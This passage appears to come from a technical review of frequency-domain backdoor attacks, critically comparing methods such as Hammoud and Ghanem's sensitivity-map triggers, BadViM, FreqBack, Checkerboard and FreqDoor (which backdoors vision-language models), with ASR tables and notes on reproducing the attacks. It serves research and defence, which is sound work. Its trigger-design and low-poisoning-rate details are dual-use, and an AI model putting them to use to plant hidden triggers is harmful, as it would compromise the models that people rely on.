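The first term is the same for every image, but the second is the image's own content at the chosen frequencies. Suppose A sets one coefficient to 2. An image whose coefficient is 5 changes by −3, and an image whose coefficient is −1 changes by +3, so the attack adds the same wave to both with opposite signs. If the coefficient is 2i, the change is 2 − 2i, a wave of a different size, shifted by an eighth of a cycle. Hammoud and Ghanem call the attack "spatially dynamic" because the change depends on the image. They also accurately compare it to stamping a patch on an image. A white stamp changes dark pixels more than light ones, but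 the stamped area looks the same in every picture. Likewise, the poisoned images all have the same coefficients at the k chosen frequencies.

Replacement also sets a minimum size for the change. If the phases of natural images are random, the mean squared change at each frequency is |A|² plus the images' original average power there. Under the 1/f rule, an image has seven times as much amplitude at 2 cycles as at 14, so removing its content is much more visible at 2 cycles. The attack is therefore easiest to hide when the network is most sensitive to high frequencies.

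The recipe omits the fact that coefficients come in mirrored pairs. If the mask contains only one member of a pair, the inverse transform gives complex numbers instead of pixels. Keeping only the real part then averages the old and new coefficients, so some of the original content survives. Making the mask symmetric before applying it prevents this.

If the single value used throughout a channel is a real number, every wave in the fixed pattern has a crest at the top-left pixel, and the crests add up to a bright spot there. When the pattern uses 100 of the 1,024 coefficients of a CIFAR-10 channel, this pixel holds 9.8% of the pattern's squared norm, about 100 times what it would hold if the norm were spread evenly. A network could learn the spot much as it would learn a stamp in the corner of the image. Hammoud and Ghanem also tried random values, which would break up the spot if they varied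 in sign, and a ResNet18 still reached an ASR of 97.58% at a 1% poisoning rate. This suggests that the spot is probably not essential, but they don't give the range of the random values, so the signs may not have varied.

### How strong the trigger is

The trigger is a mixture of many waves. On CIFAR-10, Hammoud and Ghanem replace 9.8% to 16.6% of the coefficients, or 100 to 170 cells of the map. On ImageNet, they replace 0.9% to 2.0%, or about 450 to 1,000 cells. They choose k and the values in A together to keep the average L2 norm of the change below 1 on the small-image datasets and below 2 on ImageNet.

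Each wave is therefore very faint. If 100 cells make 50 waves and the trigger divides a norm of 1 equally among them and the three colour channels, each wave has a norm of about 0.08 per channel and changes no pixel by more than one step out of 255. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 maps use waves with a norm of 4, about 50 times as strong. If Hammoud and Ghanem mapped their networks at a similar strength, they ranked the frequencies by how badly a strong wave disrupts the network, then used waves too faint to disrupt it much. The ranking could differ at the trigger's strength, and mapping again at a norm near 0.1 would test this.

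On ImageNet, the poisoned images have a PSNR of 46.2 to 47.6 dB, which corresponds to norms of about 1.6 to 1.9 over the three channels and is consistent with the stated limit. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the reported PSNR is 43.15 dB, or a typical change of about 1.8 steps. An attack that blends a second picture into the image has a much lower reported PSNR of 19.18 dB on ImageNet.

### How many poisoned images the trigger needs

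Hammoud and Ghanem tested six architectures on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of coefficients they replaced and the attack success rate (ASR) at each poisoning rate, in per cent.

| Network | Coefficients replaced | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| ResNet34 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 66.5 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 99.6 |
| ResNet50 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 87.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
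| DenseNet121 | 16.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| VGG19 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| WideResNet34 | 14.7 | 84.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

The ImageNet results cover five of these networks.

| Network | Coefficients replaced | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 87.74 | 98.01 | 98.32 |
| ResNet34 | 1.6 | 84.70 | 95.96 | 98.87 | 98.95 |
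| ResNet50 | 1.0 | 96.00 | 98.03 | 98.85 | 99.25 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.0 | 95.32 | 98.05 | 99.34 | 99.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.9 | 91.96 | 96.64 | 95.38 | 97.51 |

The attack success rate (ASR) often rises abruptly as the poisoning rate increases. On ImageNet, the trigger almost never worked against ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 6,400 images, but worked on 87.74% of test images at 1%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR against VGG19 rose from 1.6% with 200 poisoned images to 99.4% with 500. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a small number of mislabelled images individually, without learning anything that applies to new images with the same trigger. Testing at a single poisoning rate could therefore make the same attack look useless or nearly perfect, depending on the rate.

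The high ASRs come from the poisoned training, because the trigger pattern by itself pushes few images into the target class. Wherever the backdoor failed in the two tables above, under 2% of triggered images were classified as the target class. Unpoisoned ResNet18 networks assigned at most 5.9% of CIFAR-10 images to that class when the images carried triggers designed for other architectures.

VGG19 needed the most poisoned data on every small-image dataset. On CIFAR-100, its ASR was 0.40% at a 1% poisoning rate and 99.00% at 3%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the ASR rose from 2.95% at 0.4% to 88.41% at 1%. Hammoud and Ghanem attribute this to VGG19's lack of skip connections. They argue that a faint signal is diluted as it passes through the layers, whereas a ResNet's skip connections carry it forward.

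Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. On ImageNet at a 0.5% rate, VGG19 reached an ASR of 91.96%, while ResNet18, which has skip connections, reached 0.17%. VGG19's late onset on CIFAR-10 also depends on the values in the trigger. At a 0.4% rate, its ASR was 1.6% with the standard design, 56.7% with random values and 66.4% with one value shared by all three channels. The training may have differed too, because ResNet18's clean accuracy was about a point lower in the runs with other values. If a lack of skip connections were the main obstacle, changing the trigger's values should not help so much.

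The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the exact position of each jump is uncertain. VGG19's ASR on ImageNet even fell slightly when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 2%. Differences of a point or two between networks therefore mean little, but the jumps from near zero to above 85% are too large to be noise.

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest loss in any setting was 1.6 points, for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 at a 1% rate, where the backdoor didn't work. On ImageNet the largest loss was about one point, for ResNet50 at 3%. A victim who knew only roughly what accuracy to expect would have no reason to reject these networks.

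Similar results are possible without a map. Hammoud and Ghanem compare their attack with FTrojan, an earlier attack that alters one middle and one high frequency, both chosen arbitrarily. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19 and a 3% poisoning rate, FTrojan had an ASR of 99.99% and their attack had 99.43%. Their attack's clean accuracy was one point higher, and its PSNR was about 2 dB higher.

### One training run, or two target classes

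The standard method requires the attacker to train two networks, one to map and one to poison. Hammoud and Ghanem also describe a version with only one network, which the attacker trains on clean images until it performs reasonably well, maps, and then trains further on poisoned data. They call the results fairly similar, but at a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate with this version fell from 99.4% to 96.0% for ResNet18 and to 81.8% for VGG19.

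The same map can supply triggers for several target classes. Hammoud and Ghanem randomly divided the selected frequencies into two equal groups and assigned one to each of two classes. At a 1% poisoning rate, the two triggers reached ASRs of 98.9% and 96.6% on ResNet18. Half of the selected frequencies are evidently enough for a strong trigger, and the network can learn to associate each half with a different class.

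### FreqBack, the attack behind BadViM

Wu and Zhang credit their use of a map to "FreqBack", an attack on time-series classifiers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed it for data such as accelerometer readings and the power use of household devices (*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, 2025). They adapted Yin and colleagues' map to one dimension and recorded the mean rise in loss for each frequency and each channel of the signal. Recurrent networks were generally more sensitive to low frequencies, and convolutional and self-attention networks to middle and high ones.

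FreqBack then optimises a trigger for each sample. If p is the trigger's spectrum, S the map, C the number of channels and ỹ the target label, the attacker minimises

$$\ell\big(f(X+\mathcal F^{-1}(p)),\tilde y\big)+\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{m=1}^{C}\|S_m-p_m\|_2^2+\beta\big(\|p\|_2^2+\|\mathcal F^{-1}(p)\|_2^2\big)$$

The first term pushes the network towards the target label, the second pulls the trigger's spectrum towards the map, and the third keeps the trigger small. The attacker fine-tunes the network on the poisoned samples, generates new triggers for the updated network, and repeats both steps. The second term subtracts a Fourier coefficient from a rise in loss. These have different units, so the term's effect depends on how the data are scaled and on the weight α.

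Huang and colleagues report an average attack success rate above 90% for five networks on eight datasets, with clean accuracy falling by less than 3%. On UWave, a hand-gesture dataset, FreqBack averaged 91.1% when each poisoned sample had its own random target label, compared with 62.0% for triggers from PGD, a standard gradient attack. With a single target label, the usual setting for images, a competing method that trains a separate network to generate triggers had a higher success rate (99.0% against 97.1%) but reduced clean accuracy more.

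### BadViM's trigger

BadViM keeps FreqBack's map and its alternation between triggers and training, but it doesn't optimise the trigger. In each round, the attacker maps the current network again and records the top k per cent of frequencies in a mask, M. The attacker then draws complex Gaussian noise, N, with mean zero, and sets it to zero outside the mask:

$$\delta=\mathcal F^{-1}(N\odot M),\qquad x_p=\mathrm{clip}(x_c+\delta,0,1)$$

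Here x_c is the clean image and x_p is the poisoned one. The pattern δ is the same for every image, apart from clipping, because BadViM adds to the coefficients instead of replacing them. Wu and Zhang call δ a "resonant frequency trigger". They show a few triggers but no sensitivity map, so readers can't see which frequencies resonate or whether the ranking stabilizes during training.

Wu and Zhang also don't say whether the attacker draws new noise in each round. If so, the network is trained on many patterns that share a set of frequencies, and it may learn to respond to unusual power at those frequencies. If the attacker reuses one draw, the network can learn a fixed pattern, as it would with any blended image. The difference matters to a defender who wants to reconstruct the trigger. Wu and Zhang don't give k or the strength of the noise either. They report no PSNR or norm, so their claim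 that the trigger is imperceptible rests on the example images.

### Aligning hidden states

As Vision Mamba reads an image patch by patch, it keeps a running summary, the hidden state h, which it updates at patch i by

$$h(i)=\bar A_i\,h(i-1)+\bar B_i\,x_i$$

Here x_i is the content of the patch, Ā_i determines how much of the old state is kept, and B̄_i determines how much of the new patch is added. According to Wu and Zhang, the state after the last patch represents the whole image and determines the class.

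BadViM trains the network to give triggered images the target label, and it also controls this final state directly. The attacker averages the final states of clean images from the target class to get a typical state h_t, and updates the average during training. The loss includes the squared distance ‖g(x_p) − h_t‖², where g(x_p) is the final state for a triggered image. This pushes the network's internal summary of a triggered frog picture toward that of an ordinary picture of the target class.

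The printed loss for poisoned images, however, doesn't match this description. It reads

$$\mathcal L_p=\mathcal L_{CE}\big(f(x_c),y_c\big)+\lambda\,\|g(x_p)-h_t\|_2^2$$

The first term uses the clean image and its correct label y_c, so it repeats the clean loss already in the total. This is probably a misprint, because according to the surrounding text the term should use the triggered image and the target label. The difference matters for anyone reproducing the attack, since the corrected loss adds alignment to ordinary poisoning, while in the printed loss only the alignment part involves the trigger. The printed loss could still plant a backdoor, because an image with the target class's typical state should receive that class's label.

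### Whether a wave survives where a patch fades

Wu and Zhang argue that Vision Mamba resists small patches but not triggers that cover the whole image. A patch enters the hidden state once, and every later update shrinks its contribution. A trigger that is present in every patch of the image keeps returning, so the network never has time to forget it. If δ_i is the part of the trigger in patch i, and the trigger doesn't alter Ā and B̄, it changes the final state by

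$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{N}\bar A_j\Big)\bar B_i\,\delta_i$$

A simple example shows how much a trigger's effect depends on the kind of wave. The example uses 196 patches, as in a 224×224 image with 16-pixel patches, and a scalar state with Ā = 0.9 and B̄ = 1. Every trigger has a total L2 norm of 1, so one spread evenly over all the patches has a strength of 1/14 in each.

| Trigger | Size of the change in the final state |
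|---|---|
| In the last patch only | 1 |
| In one patch, 50 steps before the end | 0.005 |
| In all patches, with the same sign | 0.71 |
| In all patches, with alternating signs | 0.04 |
| In all patches, with random signs | 0.16 (typical) |

The argument holds in part, since every spread-out trigger has a larger effect than the patch 50 steps from the end. But the effect accumulates strongly only when the trigger looks the same in each patch, which requires waves with a whole number of cycles per patch. BadViM's noise mixes many frequencies at random phases, so the last row is the closest match. A single patch placed at random has the same root-mean-square effect as that row, 0.16, because large effects at a few positions near the end offset small effects elsewhere. Spreading the trigger therefore makes its effect more dependable but no stronger on average.

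An attacker can also choose where to put a patch. Vision Mamba scans the image in both directions, so a patch that comes first in one scan comes last in the other, and fading should mainly protect the middle of the sequence. Real networks also have many state values that fade at different speeds, and Ā and B̄ depend on the input. The formula is a reason to compare patches and waves of equal norm experimentally, under the same loss and poisoning rate, but Wu and Zhang don't report such an experiment.

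### BadViM's results

Wu and Zhang tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. ViM-Tiny and VMamba-Tiny are state-space models. MambaOut-Tiny has a similar design without the state-space part, and ResNet-18 is an ordinary convolutional network. Wu and Zhang report a poisoning rate of 10% for their comparison with other attacks.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy, clean → backdoored | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet subset accuracy, clean → backdoored | ImageNet subset ASR |
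|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.13 → 94.97 | 99.98 | 78.51 → 78.21 | 99.75 |
| ViM-Tiny | 87.95 → 88.01 | 99.79 | 78.65 → 78.62 | 99.94 |
| VMamba-Tiny | 86.73 → 86.12 | 99.54 | 81.76 → 81.24 | 99.97 |
| MambaOut-Tiny | 88.14 → 87.46 | 98.03 | 83.49 → 82.57 | 98.89 |

The attack clearly works, and it lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. But only three of the eight attack success rates are above 99.8%, the level claimed in the text for all datasets, and the lowest is 98.03%.

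The table gives little support to the theory about forgetting. ResNet-18 does not process images as a sequence of patches, so forgetting cannot explain why it had the highest ASR on CIFAR-10. MambaOut, the other network without a state-space part, scored one to two points below the state-space models, which is too small a difference to show that BadViM exploits a weakness specific to them. All four networks have ASRs so close to 100% that the test can hardly distinguish between them. Lower poisoning rates would separate them better, as they did in Hammoud and Ghanem's experiments.

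Wu and Zhang also never remove one part of BadViM at a time, so their results don't show which part is responsible. They don't compare the sensitive frequencies with random ones or train without the alignment loss. An attacker who controls the whole training process and poisons a tenth of the data could probably succeed with many kinds of trigger. Hammoud and Ghanem reached 99.97% on VGG19 at the same rate by poisoning data alone.

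Wu and Zhang's comparison with earlier attacks is also weak. Their table lists a clean accuracy of 94.00% on the ImageNet subset for ResNet-18 under an attack called QRDBA, although the same network without a backdoor has 78.51%. A backdoor wouldn't raise accuracy by 15 points, so the two figures must come from different experimental set-ups. The table has a similar mismatch for BadScan, an attack on VMamba. QRDBA's ASR on ResNet-18 was also only 55.93% on CIFAR-10, so its low ASR on VMamba (44.43%) is not good evidence that state-space models forget triggers.

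### Other ways to choose the frequencies

*TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for time-series forecasting networks and adapts FreqBack to this setting as one of the attacks to defend against. The adapted version learns a single trigger for all samples instead of one for each, and computes the sensitivity map only for the part of the series where the trigger goes.

*3S-Attack* (2025) also starts from a clean network, but chooses frequencies using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image on which the network's decision depends, instead of testing single waves. The attacker multiplies an image of the target class by these highlights and compares its cosine transforms before and after. The attacker then uses the frequencies whose magnitudes hardly differ as the trigger, on the assumption that the network relies on them. This assumption is questionable if the threshold for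 this difference is absolute, because a coefficient close to zero in both transforms would pass whether or not the network uses it.

An attacker without access to the victim's network can search for a trigger by trial and error. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches over frequencies and perturbation sizes together and scores each candidate on a stand-in classifier. Each score reflects the whole trigger at the strength the attacker will use, whereas a sensitivity map tests one wave at a time. *WPDA* (2024) infers the important frequency regions from the dataset by wavelet analysis, which divides an image by frequency and position.

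*FreqDoor* (2026) backdoors models that process images and text together, and tests the trigger's frequencies after training, with the backdoored model fixed. On InstructBLIP, restricting the trigger to low frequencies gave an ASR of 50.4%, compared with 4.0% for middle frequencies and 3.2% for high ones. But the low-frequency trigger had a PSNR of 29.23 dB, against 47.68 dB for the high-frequency one, which means its norm was more than eight times as large. Its success could be due to its size as much as to its frequency. And since the model had already learned the full trigger, the test measures which parts of that trigger the model came to depend on. These may differ from the frequencies at which a new trigger would be easiest to plant.

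## How to judge whether the map makes the trigger work

Map-based triggers reach high attack success rates (ASRs), but so do hand-chosen triggers. To test whether the map helps, researchers have to change the trigger's frequencies while keeping its strength, the number of waves and the number of poisoned images the same. Each published comparison controls only some of these factors.

### Sensitive, random and insensitive frequencies

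Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned a ResNet18 on ImageNet using the most sensitive frequencies in the clean network's map. They then repeated the attack with two random sets of frequencies and two sets of the least sensitive ones. The L2 norms in the table follow from the PSNRs they report.

| Frequencies | PSNR | L2 norm | ASR at 1% poisoning | ASR at 2% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.26 dB | 1.7 | 87.74% | 98.01% |
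| Random, first set | 47.62 dB | 1.6 | 53.91% | 60.49% |
| Random, second set | 46.62 dB | 1.8 | 56.88% | 66.11% |
| Least sensitive, first set | 51.23 dB | 1.1 | 22.58% | 55.96% |
| Least sensitive, second set | 31.23 dB | 10.6 | 0.31% | 92.81% |

The most sensitive frequencies did best at both rates, leading by more than 30 percentage points at the 1% rate. Clean accuracy was about 67% in every run. Hammoud and Ghanem's explanation is that a network relies on its most sensitive frequencies to classify images, so it easily learns a trigger placed there.

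The random sets give the fairest comparison because their PSNRs are within 0.7 dB of the sensitive set's. However, each frequency had only a 0.005 probability of entering a random set, so these sets held about 250 of the map's 50,176 cells, while the sensitive set held about 1,000. The random sets also included low frequencies, where photographs have most of their power. Because this attack replaces an image's coefficients, much of the measured change at low frequencies comes from removing the image's own content. At equal PSNR, the fixed pattern the network is supposed to learn is therefore fainter, which may be why the random triggers did worse.

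The results for the two sets of least sensitive frequencies are even harder to interpret. Their PSNRs differ by 20 dB, which means one trigger has ten times the norm of the other. Hammoud and Ghanem controlled the PSNR by varying the number of frequencies, but they don't report how many they used. At a 1% poisoning rate, the stronger trigger almost never worked, while the fainter one worked on more than a fifth of the images. At 2%, the stronger trigger worked far more often than the fainter one.

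A likely reason is that ASR jumps suddenly, as it also does in their other results. The sensitive trigger's ASR jumped between 0.5% and 1%, and the strong insensitive trigger's between 1% and 2%, so the test at 1% came after the first jump but before the second. At 2% their ASRs were only about five points apart, although the insensitive trigger needed more than six times the norm to reach a similar ASR.

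The experiment tested only one sensitive set and two sets of each of the other kinds, with no repeated runs reported, so it can't show how much of each difference is due to chance. It is evidence that the choice of frequencies matters, but it doesn't identify which property of the frequencies makes the difference.

Maps of the poisoned networks give another reason to doubt that the clean network's map makes the trigger work. The network trained with random frequencies had new sensitive spots at exactly those frequencies, and the one trained with the least sensitive frequencies had become far more sensitive overall, so training had created sensitivity where the clean network had little. In the standard attack, the poisoned network also doesn't start from the clean network's weights.

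### Using another network's frequencies

If a trigger works because it matches the victim network's weaknesses, frequencies chosen for a different network should work less well. Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with triggers designed for three other networks. They reused both the frequencies and the values placed there. The table compares these triggers with ones that use ResNet18's own frequencies.

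| Source of the frequencies | Clean accuracy at 0.4% | ASR at 0.1% | ASR at 0.4% | ASR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard values | 94.20% | 1.54% | 85.05% | 99.44% |
| ResNet18, random values | 93.16% | 2.64% | 90.11% | 97.58% |
| ResNet18, same value in all channels | 92.89% | 1.76% | 92.08% | 98.24% |
| WideResNet34 | 93.17% | 2.86% | 93.63% | 99.12% |
| ResNet34 | 93.14% | 35.82% | 95.16% | 98.46% |
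| VGG19 | 92.79% | 50.77% | 95.16% | 96.92% |

At a 0.4% poisoning rate, or 200 images, all three borrowed triggers beat the standard one by more than eight points. Part of that gap may come from a difference in training, because the standard runs had about a point more clean accuracy. The two variants with other values are a closer match in clean accuracy, and the borrowed triggers still did slightly better. With only 50 poisoned images, VGG19's trigger worked on half the test images, while ResNet18's own triggers hardly worked.

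Almost all of these ASRs are multiples of 1/455, so Hammoud and Ghanem probably measured them on 455 triggered images. With that many images, an ASR near 90% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error, so the lead of one to five points over the two variants could be due to chance. The results still give no sign that a network's own map is better than another network's.

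A map of another network could still be useful, because networks trained on the same images may be sensitive to much the same frequencies. A borrowed set of frequencies would then be nearly the same as the network's own. Counting the shared frequencies would test this. Two random sets of 100 cells on a 32×32 grid would have about 10 in common, so an overlap of 60 or 70 would make the borrowed masks a very weak test. Hammoud and Ghanem show pictures of the masks but don't report the overlap.

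### Triggers that need no map

Barni, Kallas and Tondi's SIG attack (2019) adds one hand-picked sinusoid to images of the target class without changing their labels. Hammoud and Ghanem report that it had a 99.23% attack success rate on VGG19 and CIFAR-10 at a 3% poisoning rate, compared with 99.43% for their own attack. But SIG's PSNR was 25.12 dB, compared with 43.15 dB for theirs, so the norm of its perturbation was about eight times as large.

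FTrojan is much fainter. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and divide it into 32×32 blocks. In both colour channels of every block, they add a fixed amount to two cosine patterns, one with about 7.5 cycles in each direction and the other with about 15.5. They use the colour channels because people notice colour changes less than brightness changes. The higher frequency is hard to see but can be erased by a smoothing filter, and the lower one is meant to survive such filters. None of these reasons is based on the network's sensitivity, yet the average ASR across their datasets was 98.78%.

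LFBA, the attack in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, searches for three frequencies within the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. The attacker scores each candidate by briefly training a stand-in network on images poisoned with it, then adding the network's loss on triggered images to a penalty for the size of the change. The aim is to minimise this score, but the printed algorithm keeps a candidate when its score rises, so reproducing the attack requires reversing that comparison. The search takes far more computation than a map, but it directly measures whether a network learns the trigger.

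SIG and FTrojan show that an attacker doesn't need a map when the poisoning rate is high, but they can't show whether a map would help when the rate is low. At poisoning rates of 3% to 10% on VGG19, SIG, FTrojan and the map-based attack all had attack success rates above 99%, so a better choice of frequencies could barely have raised them.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder task, in which the attacker can alter only a few images of the target class, must keep the correct labels, and designs the trigger without seeing any data or training any network. The trigger is a one-pixel checkerboard, the highest frequency on the grid, added equally to all three colour channels. It changes each pixel by 10 steps out of 255, or by 16 on IN-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

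With 20 poisoned images out of 50,000, the checkerboard reached an ASR of 95.72% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. A single poisoned image gave 74.41%. Unpoisoned networks assigned at most 5.20% of the triggered images to the target class, so the pattern has too little effect without poisoning to explain these rates. IN-100 needed many more poisoned images. With 520, or 40% of the target class, the ASR was 83.76%.

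Under the same limits on CIFAR-10, SIG's sinusoid reached 0.36%. It reached 92.5% in a separate comparison that used 500 images and SIG's published settings. Both attacks repeat a regular wave across the image, so frequency is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. An ordinary sinusoid has half the energy of a checkerboard with the same peak, which seems too small a difference to explain a gap of 95 points.

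We can't tell from the 20 images whether the checkerboard is a better trigger than a map-based one, because the two attacks differ in strength, labels and training. Changing every pixel by 10 steps gives a PSNR of about 28 dB and a norm between five and six times that of Hammoud and Ghanem's VGG19 trigger on the same dataset. Their attacker also changes the labels, which makes the trigger easier to learn.

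### Why a trigger may be easy to learn where images vary little

The checkerboard comes from a different theory. According to Yang and colleagues, a good trigger should stand out from the natural variation between images, whatever the network's weaknesses. They measure this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, the squared distance between the averages of two groups divided by the sum of their variances.

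For a single wave the calculation is short. Let U be a wave with norm 1, and measure how much of it an image contains by multiplying the image by U pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Across clean images, this number has some average and a variance P, which is the image power at that frequency. Adding a trigger v·U to every image raises the average by v and leaves the variance at P. The ratio is then

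$$\text{separability}=\frac{v^2}{P+P}=\frac{v^2}{2P}$$

The score rises with the trigger's energy and falls with the power of the images at the trigger's frequency. If the amounts of different waves in an image are uncorrelated, the score of a trigger made of several waves is the sum of their separate scores. For a fixed total energy, the score is therefore highest when all the energy is at the frequency where images have the least power.

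If image power falls as 1/f², the checkerboard is the highest-scoring frequency. On a 32×32 grid, it has 16 cycles in each direction, so f² is 16² + 16² = 512. The slowest wave has f² = 1, so the checkerboard scores 512 times as high at equal energy.

Suppose the pixels of grey images have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. A checkerboard of 10 steps has a norm of 1.25, and the amount of checkerboard in clean images has a standard deviation of only 0.08, so the trigger moves an image about 16 standard deviations from the average. The slowest wave with the same norm moves it only 0.7 standard deviations, so many clean images already contain as much of that wave as a triggered one does.

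Yang and colleagues reach the same pattern without using frequencies. They assume that neighbouring pixels in natural images are usually similar, and approximate the score by summing the squared differences between each pixel and its horizontal and vertical neighbours. If every value in the pattern lies between −1 and 1, each pair of neighbours contributes at most (1 − (−1))² = 4. Only the checkerboard and its copy with the signs reversed reach this maximum at every pair.

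This theory can also explain Hammoud and Ghanem's ablation, in which the random and insensitive sets contained low frequencies. A trigger is less separable at low frequencies, whether or not the clean network is sensitive to it. Both theories predict that the sensitive set should perform best, so the ablation isn't evidence for one over the other.

### How well image statistics predict the results

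Yang and colleagues tested eight patterns on CIFAR-10 with the same network, 20 poisoned images and a limit of 10/255. All except the random colour noise have the same energy. The scores in the table apply the 1/f² rule and are scaled so that the slowest wave at the same energy scores 1.

| Pattern | Score under the 1/f² rule | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 512 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 256 | 84.01% |
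| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 256 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 128 | 33.93% |
| Random black-and-white noise | about 171 | 4.15% |
| Random colour noise | – | 0.64% |
| Numerical optimum from CIFAR-10 statistics, grey | – | 93.48% |
| Numerical optimum from CIFAR-10 statistics, any colour | – | 10.23% |

The four regular patterns come out in the order the 1/f² rule predicts. This is the best published evidence that image power matters, because energy, network and number of poisoned images were the same for all four. The rule even does better than Yang and colleagues' own approximation, which gives the stripes and the 2×2 blocks almost the same score because both change sign between about half of all pairs of neighbouring pixels.

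Other rows don't fit the 1/f² rule. Horizontal and vertical stripes should be equally easy to learn under it, but their ASRs differ by 26 points. CIFAR-10 images may have different power in the two directions, which anyone could check from the images. Five runs may also be too few to give a stable average, and the paper doesn't report the spread.

Random black-and-white noise is a more serious problem for the score. Its energy is spread over all frequencies, so it scores higher than the 2×2 blocks, yet its ASR was only an eighth of theirs. If the attacker drew one noise pattern and reused it, as with the other triggers, then the score misses some property of regular patterns that noise lacks. One possible explanation is that a small convolutional filter can recognise a regular pattern anywhere in the image, whereas a random pattern looks different in every place.

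Data augmentation would increase this advantage, because training usually includes random shifts of a few pixels. Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel only reverses its sign, but shifting random noise produces a pattern that no longer matches the original. The reversals also break an assumption of the theory, because a trigger that appears with both signs doesn't move the average. The network must instead detect an unusual amount of checkerboard of either sign. The difficulty of that task still depends on v²/P, so the ranking of the waves should stay the same.

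The last row is the strongest evidence against the theory in its pure form. Yang and colleagues estimated the statistics of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and searched numerically for the pattern with the highest separability, allowing each colour channel to differ. By the theory's measure, this pattern should have been among the best, but its ASR was 10.23%. Requiring the three channels to be equal raised the ASR to 93.48%.

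The stated reason for this requirement is that brightness at low frequencies dominates natural images, so a network should find a brightness pattern a stable cue. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, in which the attacker should avoid whatever dominates natural images. The requirement also assumes something about what networks can use, and a sensitivity map is one way to measure that. Wang and colleagues got high ASRs with colour patterns, so colour triggers are learnable under some conditions, but their standard attack changes the labels.

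### What the differences between architectures add

Image statistics are the same for every network trained on a dataset, so they can't explain why some networks learn a trigger more easily than others. Yang and colleagues trained six networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the checkerboard trigger, including CCT, a compact transformer with convolutional layers at its input.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR with 20 poisoned images | ASR with 100 poisoned images |
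|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.53% | 98.83% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 94.55% | 95.72% | – |
| VGG16 | 93.06% | 92.13% | – |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.67% | 89.09% | – |
| CCT | 88.35% | 50.23% | 76.06% |
| ViT-Small | 83.81% | 35.77% | 53.58% |

The transformers learned the trigger much less well, and the one without convolutional input layers did worst. This may be because transformers respond less to very high frequencies, as the adversarial perturbations that Ortega Caro and colleagues computed for them suggest. If so, a map of the ViT might point to a lower-frequency wave that works better.

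But the networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by ASR. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides and so learn both the normal task and the backdoor less well. Their results with pretrained networks support this. When they fine-tuned all the weights of three such networks on IN-100 with 520 poisoned images, most of the gap disappeared. The ASR was 79.21% for Swin-T, a transformer, 82.13% for ResNet-50 and 84.51% for ConvNeXt-S. Training the ViT from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the slower patterns from the comparison above would show whether its low ASR is due to the trigger's frequency or the shortage of data.

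### Evidence from low-frequency triggers

In all three vision-language models tested in *FreqDoor*, low frequencies activated the backdoor far more often than higher ones. This seems to contradict the idea that high frequencies make the best triggers.

| Model | ASR, low band | ASR, middle band | ASR, high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.4% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
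| BLIP-2 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

But the low-frequency trigger was also much stronger, with a PSNR more than 16 dB below the other two. To build a trigger, the attacker moves the clean image's amplitude at each chosen frequency part of the way towards that of another photograph and keeps the phase. Photographs have large amplitudes at low frequencies, so the same proportional step makes a much larger change there.

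In another test in the same paper, making the whole trigger fainter on InstructBLIP, by raising its PSNR from 27.75 dB to 32.96 dB, reduced the ASR from 84.4% to 31.6%. The middle and high bands were more than 12 dB fainter still, and signals that faint would probably have failed at any frequency. Testing all three bands at the same PSNR would remove this problem, but the models would still have been trained on the full trigger.

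*FreqDoor*'s training procedure suggests a case where a map could matter more. The attacker trains only a small module between the image encoder and the language model, using a 60:40 mix of clean and poisoned examples. The encoder's weights stay fixed, so unlike Hammoud and Ghanem's networks, it can't become sensitive to new frequencies. If it suppresses a wave, the module never receives the signal. A map of how far each wave moves the encoder's output should therefore predict which triggers can work. This doesn't necessarily hold when the attacker trains the whole network, because the encoder can then change.

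### An experiment that would decide

The two theories differ only at frequencies where sensitivity and image power predict different results for the trigger. An experiment that can decide between them needs triggers at frequencies covering all four combinations of high or low sensitivity and high or low image power.

| Trigger frequencies | If only sensitivity matters | If only image power matters |
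|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, low image power | Easy to learn | Easy to learn |
| Sensitive, high image power | Easy to learn | Hard to learn |
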